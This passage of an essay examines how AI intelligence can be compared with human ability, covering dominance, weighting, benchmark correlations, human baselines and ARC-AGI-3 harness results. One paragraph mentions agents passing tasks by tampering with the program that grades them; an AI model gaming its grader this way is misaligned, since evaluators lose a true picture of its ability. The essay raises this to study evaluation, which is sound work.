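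*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, points out that people can sometimes be ranked on an ability even when it combines several separate skills. Playing centre field in baseball, for example, takes running, throwing and hitting, among other skills. The writer is quite sure that every major league centre fielder is better at it than he is, because they are all better at each of those skills.

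### Three abilities and two machines

Suppose we test a person and two machines on arithmetic, factual recall and judging other people's motives, with up to 100 points for each.

| | Arithmetic | Recall | Judging motives | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System A | 95 | 90 | 30 | 71.7 | 55 |
| System B | 65 | 62 | 61 | 62.7 | 62 |

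System A beats the human if all three abilities count equally and loses if judging motives counts for 60% of the total. If arithmetic and recall split the remaining weight equally, A falls below the human once the weight on judging motives passes 52%, even though the abilities of both stay the same. System B beats the human whatever positive weights are used, because it is better at all three.

B dominates the human, which means it is at least as good on every ability compared and better on at least one. We can establish this without a common scale, because we only need to know who is better at each ability. A's lead over the human, however, can disappear if we report the results in different units. If we marked the third test out of 300 and tripled everyone's score on it, the simple average would be 100 for the human and about 91.7 for A, and B would still be ahead of both.

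Dominance is therefore a clear sense in which a machine could exceed human abilities, and Kelly's conclusion is too strong. But in most real pairs of minds, neither dominates the other. People don't dominate squirrels, which are better at remembering where acorns are buried, or pocket calculators, which are better at arithmetic. Dominance also gets harder as the list of abilities grows. If a machine had a 95% chance of beating us at each of 20 unrelated abilities, it would have about a 36% chance of beating us at all of them. With 100 abilities, the chance would be below 1%.

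Dominance also does not measure the size of the lead. B is only slightly better than the human, and hardly anyone would call it a superintelligence on these scores. A's lead in arithmetic and recall might well affect the world more than B's small lead.

Even without exact weights, we can still judge that a person is more intelligent than a squirrel, because nearly every sensible set of weights gives the same answer. Similarly, if everyone agrees that judging motives deserves between 20% and 40% of the total weight, A beats the human on every acceptable set of weights, even though its score varies with the weights chosen. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that any exact score would be arbitrary, but some rankings don't depend on an exact score. Rankings become doubtful when the acceptable weights cover a wide range and the two minds have very different strengths.

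A mind unlike ours can still dominate ours. If A's score for judging motives rose from 30 to 61, its profile would still be lopsided, but it would beat the human at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from that of AI. That difference is a reason to expect uneven profiles, but it doesn't show that a machine's weakest abilities will stay below ours. Kelly argues separately that they will, because every design involves trade-offs and a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. That is a good reason to doubt that one system will beat every specialised machine. To dominate people, however, a system only has to beat people, and engineers can give it more hardware or attach specialised programs to it. According to the Princeton post, machines are likely to overtake us gradually, one dimension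 at a time, with no single moment at which they become more intelligent.

### How many domains are there?

Bostrom's definition is weaker than dominance, since a superintelligence has to exceed humans only in "virtually all" domains of interest. But the proportion of domains in which a system exceeds humans depends on how we divide them. The hypothetical superintelligence in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* beats people in 17 domains out of 20, or 85%. Its share falls to 17 out of 47, or 36%, if we split each of the other three domains into ten, and rises to 17 out of 18, or 94%, if we merge those three into one.

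Such choices are easy to make without noticing. "Social skills" could be one domain or a dozen, including negotiating, comforting a child and telling when a colleague is lying. Mathematics could be one domain, or each of its branches could be a separate one. A list based on existing AI tests will probably divide mathematics and programming finely and leave out much of what people do with one another.

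Dominance also depends on how detailed the list is. B's score of 61 for judging motives might be the average of 80 for strangers and 42 for close friends, in which case B does not dominate a person who scores 60 for both. But a machine that beats us at every item on a detailed list also beats us on any weighted average of those items, so a claim of dominance is safer if it rests on a detailed list. According to a comment below the Princeton CITP post, we know what skills a centre fielder needs, but we may not have as good a list for intelligence.

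The choice of tasks can greatly affect how minds rank. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argued that if we average performance across all possible problems, modern AI is already smarter than any individual human. He reasoned that one AI agent could in principle combine every existing program, so it could translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and write poetry, while each person learns only a small part of what people can learn. He allowed that humanity as a whole might still outperform it.

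Most possible problems are ones that people are bad at and have no reason to solve. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. If someone cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected its million or so fibres in a random order, LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people do. The number of possible orders is astronomical, and if each counts as a separate problem, seeing normally is a tiny part of the total. By the No Free Lunch theorem, all methods also perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Yampolskiy answers that an agent with many programs can choose among them, but a rule for choosing is itself a method, so the theorem seems to cover it too.

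### Abilities as voters

We could try to avoid weighting the abilities by using only how the minds rank on each one. Combining these rankings is like counting votes, with the abilities as voters and the minds as candidates, and it has some of the well-known problems of elections.

One rule is to rank one mind above another if it is better on most abilities. Suppose there are three systems, P, Q and R. On arithmetic, the order from best to worst is P, Q, R. On recall it is Q, R, P, and on judging motives it is R, P, Q. P beats Q on two of the three abilities, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. The rule therefore puts P above Q, Q above R, and R above P, which is not a ranking.

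Another rule awards points by place. In the table above, if only A and B compete and the winner on each ability gets one point, A wins by two points to one. If the human also competes, with two points for first place and one for second, A and B tie on four points each, although neither of them has changed. If a second person joins who is slightly worse than the first at everything, and first place is now worth three points and second place two, B beats A by seven to six. Adding two people who lose to B at everything has therefore moved B above A.

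In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule of this kind is free of such problems. He considered rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking. No rule can meet all of these conditions at once:

- It gives a consistent ranking whatever the voters' preferences are.
- It ranks X above Y if every voter does.
- Its order for X and Y depends only on how the voters rank X against Y.
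- It does not simply copy the ranking of one voter.

If each ability is a voter, copying one voter would mean letting a single ability decide every comparison between minds. Ranking X above Y when every voter does would mean ranking X higher when it is stronger in every ability, which dominance already does.

There are some ways around the theorem. We can use the scores themselves as well as the order, but then we need comparable units and weights again. We can rank minds by dominance alone, which leaves many pairs unranked. Or the rankings on different abilities may turn out to be mostly the same. In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt treated AI tests as elections, with models as candidates and tasks as voters. They found that the more the rankings of models differed between tasks in a test, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking.

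### Do abilities rise and fall together?

The best reply to critics of the linear model is that abilities often correlate. Spearman found that people who did well on one test tended to do well on others. If the same is true of AI models, their overall ranking won't depend much on how each ability is weighted, and one number can summarise most of what we know about their abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, relies on this kind of correlation for its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single score for each model.

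*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. Each benchmark might measure a separate ability, so that a model's score in mathematics would not help predict how well it follows instructions. Or a single ability might account for everything the scores have in common. The evidence so far is much closer to the single ability. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac's 2024 study compared 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and one common factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). An earlier study of 29 models also found that scores mostly rose together, but less strongly, with an average correlation of 0.56. Its results required separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting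 text).

More recent studies have found an even stronger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which used 19 models and five benchmarks, reported 90%. The figure for human tests is typically 40% to 60%.

Benchmark scores rise together partly because of timing. Early models were bad at almost everything and recent ones are good at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will seem to agree if we compare models from different years. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes the effect of release dates and finds that the common factor falls from 90% to 77%, which is still high. The models also learn from much of the same text, and companies try to raise their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Either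 could make scores rise together even if no single capacity lay behind them. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that would cause it, and the correlations establish only the pattern.

Krakauer also suggests that specialised abilities are developing underneath the common factor. After he removed that factor from the five-benchmark results, competition mathematics grouped with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic grouped with writing code. The correlations between the two groups became negative. Some negative correlations were bound to appear, because removing the common factor forces each model's remaining highs and lows to roughly cancel out. With five similar tests, this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24, so the grouping of the tests is more interesting evidence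 than the negative correlations. He also found that the common factor accounted for only 64% of the variation among the four reasoning models released from September 2024, but four models are too few to show much.

A common factor is useful for comparing models with one another. If we know a new model's results on three benchmarks, we can make a good guess at a fourth. The factor is much less useful for comparing models with people, because a weakness that all models share has no effect on it. When every model has the same score on something, that score can't correlate with anything. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories, an ability that every healthy adult has.

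The choice of benchmarks limits the result in a similar way. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong common factor it reports partly as a fault in current testing, because the factor suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A sixth test of that kind would make the agreement look more impressive without measuring any new ability.

### One capacity that improves itself

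Chalmers showed that the argument for runaway progress does not need a scale for whole minds. He replaced intelligence with a capacity G that satisfies two conditions. People must be able to create a system with more G than they have, and an increase in G must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. One of his examples is programming ability. If people build a machine that programs 10% better than they do, it can then build one that is at least 10% better than itself, and so on. The 49th machine is more than 100 times as good at programming as people are.

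The argument then adds a capacity H that we care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. H must depend on G, so that a high enough level of G brings any given level of H, however high. If so, H will eventually go far beyond the human level as well, unless something stops the process. The link can be indirect, since a machine that is excellent at programming but poor at science might still write a program that is excellent at science. The link also needs to hold in only one type of system that we could build, however uneven the abilities of other types are.

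This argument avoids much of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to, since it doesn't require comparing arithmetic with sympathy. It still requires some measurement, because "ten per cent better at programming" needs a definite meaning. Chalmers admits that an argument of this kind can succeed on one measure and fail on another that stretches or compresses the scale. Thorstad's objection that the growth assumptions lack support applies here too. The conclusion covers only G and the capacities linked to it, which Chalmers thought were more likely to include the capacity to do science than the capacity to be happy.

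### An uneven profile in AI research

Designing better AI is the most obvious candidate for a capacity that improves itself, but it may be several capacities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could answer real research questions. They used the questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it has seen before.

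An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for experiments. The agents completed all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran the agents. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues gave their collaborators beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

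The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), giving one a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own early ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Both received reviews from AI tools that pointed out many of the faults the researchers later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of the money for the model unspent.

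The agents' failure to keep to a page limit is better evidence of strange intelligence than their poor research judgement. Both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. People find keeping to a page limit far easier than repairing a cluster of computers, and a single scale of difficulty can't easily explain why the agents managed only the repairs. A supporter of the linear model could explain the poor judgement more easily, because research judgement may be harder than engineering and the agents may be high enough on the scale only for engineering. Plenty of people are also excellent engineers and poor researchers, so that profile isn't very strange.

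The study is small. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. A competent researcher new to the topic might also fail to produce an acceptable paper in six days. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

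The result matters for Chalmers's argument if progress in AI depends on the judgement that the agents lacked. AI systems could then become much better at programming without becoming proportionately better at designing improved systems. But some of the work of improving AI consists of raising scores on well-defined tests, and agents have already beaten human experts at several tasks of that kind. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies consists of such tasks and how much is open-ended research.

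## Which humans, and under what conditions

The person in the three-ability example scored 60 on everything. Real people would range from near zero to full marks on each test, and most would do better at arithmetic with a calculator or an extra hour. Anyone who compares a machine with people has to choose a human baseline, and the result often depends on that choice. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) objects to the phrase "human-level AI" partly because it doesn't specify which humans the system matches, or at which capabilities.

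Yampolskiy imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company replies that most people would fail too. The customer has a right to feel cheated, but the company is right that most people can't do that multiplication in their heads. A few people can do that and far more. Someone has memorised 100,000 digits of π, but that would be a harsh standard for human-level memory.

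### From an unskilled adult to all of humanity

The best-known attempt to sort out these standards is the five "Levels of AGI" that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Position* (2023). Each level compares a system with a different part of the human population, and the same labels can apply to narrow and general systems.

| Level | Human standard | Narrow systems at this level |
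|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Smart speakers such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Spelling and grammar checkers |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) |

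In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the Emerging level among general systems and placed no general system at a higher level.

Above the lowest level, the word "skilled" limits the comparison group for a task to adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with people who are fluent and literate in English. Suppose that 50 adults in every 1,000 can read music, and that a program reads music better than ten of those 50. It beats only 20% of the people who can read music, although it beats 960 of the 1,000 adults, which sounds like an expert's result.

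Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own rule. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But most people have never learned to draw, so outdrawing them is little evidence of how the program compares with the top tenth of those who have.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a broader comparison group, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The system and these adults would take the same tests in ten areas, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The resulting profile would give the percentage of adults the system outperforms in each area. Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard with their "well-educated adult".

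According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores above the median in all ten areas can match at least half of the sample. That is true for each area separately, but the people it beats at memory may not be the same people it beats at reasoning. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would fall below the median in all of them, and a system just above every median would outscore only that person in every area. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half. Because the abilities are only partly correlated, a system at the median in every area would also have a more even profile than nearly anyone in the sample.

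The skilled-adult standard is stricter still. A Competent AGI has to reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, which would include reading a contract as well as an ordinary lawyer and an X-ray as well as an ordinary radiologist. Yampolskiy observes that only a tiny proportion of people can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics, and that we have no easy way to transfer abilities between people so that one person has them all. A system that met the standard for the modest label "Competent" would therefore have a wider range of abilities than any individual in history.

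Good's ultraintelligent machine has to meet an even higher standard, which is to beat the best person in every field. Groups set a higher standard still. A company can develop a new drug, which no chemist can do alone, because its members divide the work and check one another's results. A machine could therefore be better than every chemist at chemistry and still be unable to do what the company does. Aguirre requires full AGI to match or exceed "top human capability", and expects superintelligent systems to be able to take the place of companies, nations or civilisation as a whole.

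The higher standards are also hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in the human sample, but they note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. A sample of 1,000 adults will probably miss the world's best negotiator. Chess players have held tournaments to find out who is best for more than a century, so "better than everyone" has a fairly clear meaning for Stockfish, but most mental abilities have no such tournaments.

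### What the two sides need to share

The people an evaluator chooses need to take the same test as the machine. For Burnell and colleagues, this means the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Tools are the hardest to match. If an AI system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

One solution is to take the tools away, but this is becoming impractical. Companies sell systems that combine a model with search engines, calculators and other programs, and outsiders often can't separate the parts. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system. They admit that, oddly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Their remedy is to give the human participants the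 same tools.

Morris and colleagues suggest choosing the humans and conditions to suit the purpose of the comparison. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough for the road, we should compare it with a person driving a modern car that has driver-assistance features, since that is the likely alternative. We would learn much less from that comparison about whether the car's software perceives hazards better than an unaided person does.

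Time matters as well. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a software fault in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, but they don't count speed as purely cognitive because it also depends on hardware and network connections. A time limit can change the result of a test. If a person needs a day to solve a problem and a machine needs a minute, the machine wins a one-hour test but only draws in a one-week test.

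The number of attempts can have an even larger effect, because AI models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 30% of its attempts. If it has ten independent attempts and one success is enough, it will succeed about 97% of the time. The 97% figure is a fair measure if something can check the answers, as a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. It is misleading if a person has to pick the right answer out of ten, because that person is then doing part of the work.

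Long tasks raise a similar problem about reliability. Evaluators sometimes describe an AI agent by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Imagine an agent that completes 80% of twenty-minute tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. Its time horizon is two hours at 50% reliability but only twenty minutes at 80%. A two-hour horizon doesn't make the agent equal to a person who takes two hours, because a competent person would usually finish such a task more than half the time. The evaluator also has to decide how to count a run in which the agent passes by tampering with the program that grades it. Counting the run as a success lengthens the horizon and counting it as a failure shortens it, but either way the evaluator doesn't learn whether the agent could have done the task without cheating.

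Readers can allow for these differences only if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any difference between the human test and the AI test, and to explain why if they summarise the two sets of results differently. Without that last rule, a developer could compare a model's best run with the average person's result. Developers that have no human baseline are asked to say why.

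*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used this standard to check reports from three leading developers in spring 2025. All three developers gave some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The developers had good reason to be careful, because these tests inform decisions about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Reports on lower-stakes benchmarks probably give even less detail about the people who produced the human score.

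### The human score on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually good case because its designers thought hard about the human comparison and published much of what they did. It is the third version of Chollet's test of how efficiently a system learns, and comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. The first two versions were sets of static puzzles, while the new one is a set of small games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

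*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reported that humans could solve 100% of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The human figure means that the test group as a whole solved every game, not that each person did. A group can score 100% even if every member scores 60%, as long as they fail on different games. For the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, the designers tried every puzzle on a pool of more than 400 untrained people to make sure that it was solvable. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also tested their games on outside players and kept only the games that met their criteria for human performance, so the perfect human score is partly a result of how they chose the games.

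The AI score measures something else. For each level that a system completes, according to *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, the score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

Here a is the number of actions the system took, and h is the median number among first-time players who completed the level. A system that uses as many actions as the median player scores 1, or 100%. If it uses twice as many, it scores 0.25. If it uses half as many, the formula gives 4, but the score is capped at 1.15. A level that the system doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with six levels the last counts six times as much as the first. The total for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

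The score combines how many levels a system completes with how efficiently it completes them, and we might want to keep these apart. A system that completes the first three of six levels as efficiently as the median player and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%. A system that completes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as the median player scores 25%. Most people would say the second system understood the game better.

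The human baseline also leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose three players finish a level in 10, 20 and 40 actions and a fourth gives up. The median among those who finished is 20. The formula gives the four players scores of 115%, 100%, 25% and 0%, an average of 60%. In this example, a machine that scores 60% does about as well as the average player, even though the human baseline is set at 100%.

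### One model, two scores

When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026, the model passed the human baseline with one harness and fell well short of it with another. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of a game, passes on its moves and controls what it can carry over from one turn to the next. With the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between turns, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long histories to make room for more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings that control how much the model reasons.

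| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many on average.

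For comparing models with people, scores from the Provider Adapter seem a better guide than scores from the Standard harness, because its handling of memory is closer to the conditions that people had. Human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so they didn't have to write down every idea worth keeping before each move. The Standard harness tests how well a model can choose what to write down. ARC Prize uses it to compare models from different companies, and thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

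A third arrangement clearly favoured the machine. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. In one maze-like game it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the guards would walk. The human players could not run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

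Comparing results from different harnesses can mislead people badly. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The technology site TNW made this mistake and later corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's 7.8%.

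Cost is another condition, and the comparison depends on which costs we count. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's best runs on the whole set cost about $26,000 with the Standard harness and about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter. Most of the human fee paid for people's time and willingness. The energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game at ordinary electricity prices. The fee is the relevant cost for a company that wants the work done, but a biologist might compare energy use instead.

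About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline, and ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. The result therefore shows that Astra learns these games in fewer moves than a typical member of the public who finishes them. It does not show how Astra would do against people who play puzzle games every day, who would be the natural comparison group for Morris and colleagues. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which problems outside games rarely have.

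### From a score to an ability

A test records only performance, so we have to infer ability from it, and the inference can be wrong. A system may have the ability but fail because of how the test presents the problem, or it may lack the ability and pass by using some other method.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on one game was clearly due to the test's format. In July 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. When OpenAI let Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history, Sol solved all six levels. Someone who had seen only the leaderboard might have concluded that Sol couldn't work out the rules. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize later found the same kind of effect when it tested Astra.

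*DiG-bench* (2026) tested another feature of the format by rebuilding five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text in place of the coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had the efficiency advantage they had shown on the originals. This suggests that models had more trouble with the grids than with discovering rules. The evidence is limited because some of the puzzles are spatial and the text versions do not reproduce them exactly. The change may also have made the games harder for people, who can easily see that two shapes match but find it tedious to compare two strings of letters. Visual and spatial reasoning are also cognitive abilities, and a model that can play only the text versions may still lack them.

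Success can be just as hard to interpret. The designers of ARC-AGI kept test puzzles secret so that models could not memorise the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can get around this by having a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and learn from its successful reasoning, millions of times over. A secret puzzle may then closely resemble ones the model has practised on. The paper suggests that something like this probably happened with the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

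The model had almost certainly been trained on ARC puzzles, but it may still have been able to solve new ones. A person who has practised thousands of similar puzzles still has to solve the next one. However, it is unfair to compare the model with people who were seeing such puzzles for the first time. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, which discounts practice, the two results measure different things even if the scores are equal. The same doubt applies to Astra, since developers could see the public ARC-AGI-3 games and could in principle have trained models on many like them.

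An evaluator can detect some shortcuts by changing the test. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite research on medical tests in which models still answered correctly when key information was missing, and became unreliable after small changes to the questions. If a system can answer a question about a scan without the scan, its correct answer is not evidence that it can read one. The same is true of a doctor who guesses the diagnosis from the wording of the question.

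Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even if the material included warnings about uncertainty. A test that recorded only whether the ratings matched would have missed this difference, which matters because people who rely on such ratings need to know which are doubtful.

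People often judge humans more generously than machines. When a chess champion with a fever loses, we blame the fever, but when a model fails with an awkward harness, many of us blame the model. We make the opposite mistake when we treat a law exam like an IQ test and assume that a model that passes can also do the other things that people who pass can usually do. Varying the conditions guards against both mistakes. A failure that disappears when the format changes was probably due to the format. If a model no longer succeeds when someone rewords the questions, it probably relied on a shortcut.

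### Has AI already reached human level?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that current large language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. They used an individual human as the baseline. In an article by Johnson for their university, Chen explained that people often demand that an AGI know everything and solve every problem, which no individual can do. Chen thinks that if we credit ordinary individuals with general intelligence, we should credit the models with it too.

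Chen and colleagues divided their evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, as in Turing's test. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real people to be human. The next tier is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not require the third.

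The 73% figure shows that GPT-4.5 fitted the judges' idea of a person better than some actual people did, not that it was better than people at being human. The test was therefore partly a measure of the judges. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar complaint about an earlier program, Eugene Goostman, which reportedly passed by using conversational tricks and exploiting gullible judges.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject the conclusion of Chen and colleagues because they use a different standard. In their view, AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and a high score on known tests is not enough. They find that current models lack lasting goals, depend heavily on people to set up and check their work, and become unreliable outside test conditions. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will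 raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence.

The economic evidence only weakly supports a claim about minds. Companies can be slow to use a capable system for legal or practical reasons, and Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. The argument about novelty is stronger, but newer results have made it harder to assess. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test this kind of adaptation, and within six months the best score rose from below 1% to 62.7% with the Standard harness. But Kirgis and colleagues found in July 2026 that agents could do all the engineering in a research project and still reach conclusions that experts rejected. Current systems seem to handle unfamiliar problems well when the goal and the feedback are clear, but much less well otherwise.

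Reliability is also a questionable standard if people don't meet it. Chen and colleagues point out that humans have false memories and make biased judgements, often with great confidence, and we don't deny them general intelligence for that reason. But the kinds of error may matter as well as their number. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of the claim on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, a commenter remarks that a philosophy professor can say roughly where an answer is likely to be weak, which a language model can't reliably do. The experiment with news sources supports this.

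Chen and colleagues argue that we never look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer it from what they say and do, and we should treat machines the same way. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher in the same discussion, replies that behaviour is only part of our evidence about people. We also know that they are human and produced their answers with a human brain, without help from a phone. He compares this to judging fruit in a shop. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. So he thinks it isn't biased to ask for more evidence from a machine that engineers trained to produce humanlike answers.

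This argument justifies asking for more evidence, but it doesn't settle what would be enough. Maudlin says he would not accept output alone, however good, because a look-up table could produce it. Legg and Hutter would call the table intelligent, so part of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means and would remain even with a perfect human baseline.

Daniel Story finds a shift in the standard used by Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. But in reply to the objection that language models have no bodies, they call the demand for a body "an anthropocentric bias" and cite Stephen Hawking, whose physical disability did not reduce his intelligence. Story answers that the definition was already anthropocentric, so if some human cognitive tasks involve controlling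 a body, those tasks count too. *Position* avoids this problem by excluding physical tasks from the start. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a related slip, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", because a system might have some general intelligence, as apes presumably do, without coming anywhere near the human range.

Taking an individual as the baseline raises a further difficulty. Hardly anyone wins an olympiad gold medal, and fewer still could solve PhD-level problems in several fields, so the evidence for the expert tier comes from a standard far above the ordinary person. But GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which puts it below almost everyone in that ability. Chen and colleagues can correctly reply that someone with severe amnesia may still be intelligent. However, that person has lost an ability people normally have, and we wouldn't describe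 their memory as being at human level.

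## Faster, more numerous or better in quality

Even after we choose which people to compare a machine with, and under what conditions, it could surpass them in different ways. It might do what people do in far less time, combine the work of very many minds, or do things people can't do at all. Bostrom's 2014 book calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

| Form | What it exceeds | Example |
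|---|---|---|
| Speed | The pace of human thought | A simulated human brain on very fast hardware |
| Collective | What any existing group or system can do | Millions of well-organised human-level minds |
| Quality | The kinds of thinking people can manage | A mind that compares with ours as ours does with a chimpanzee's |

### Ten thousand years of thinking in one

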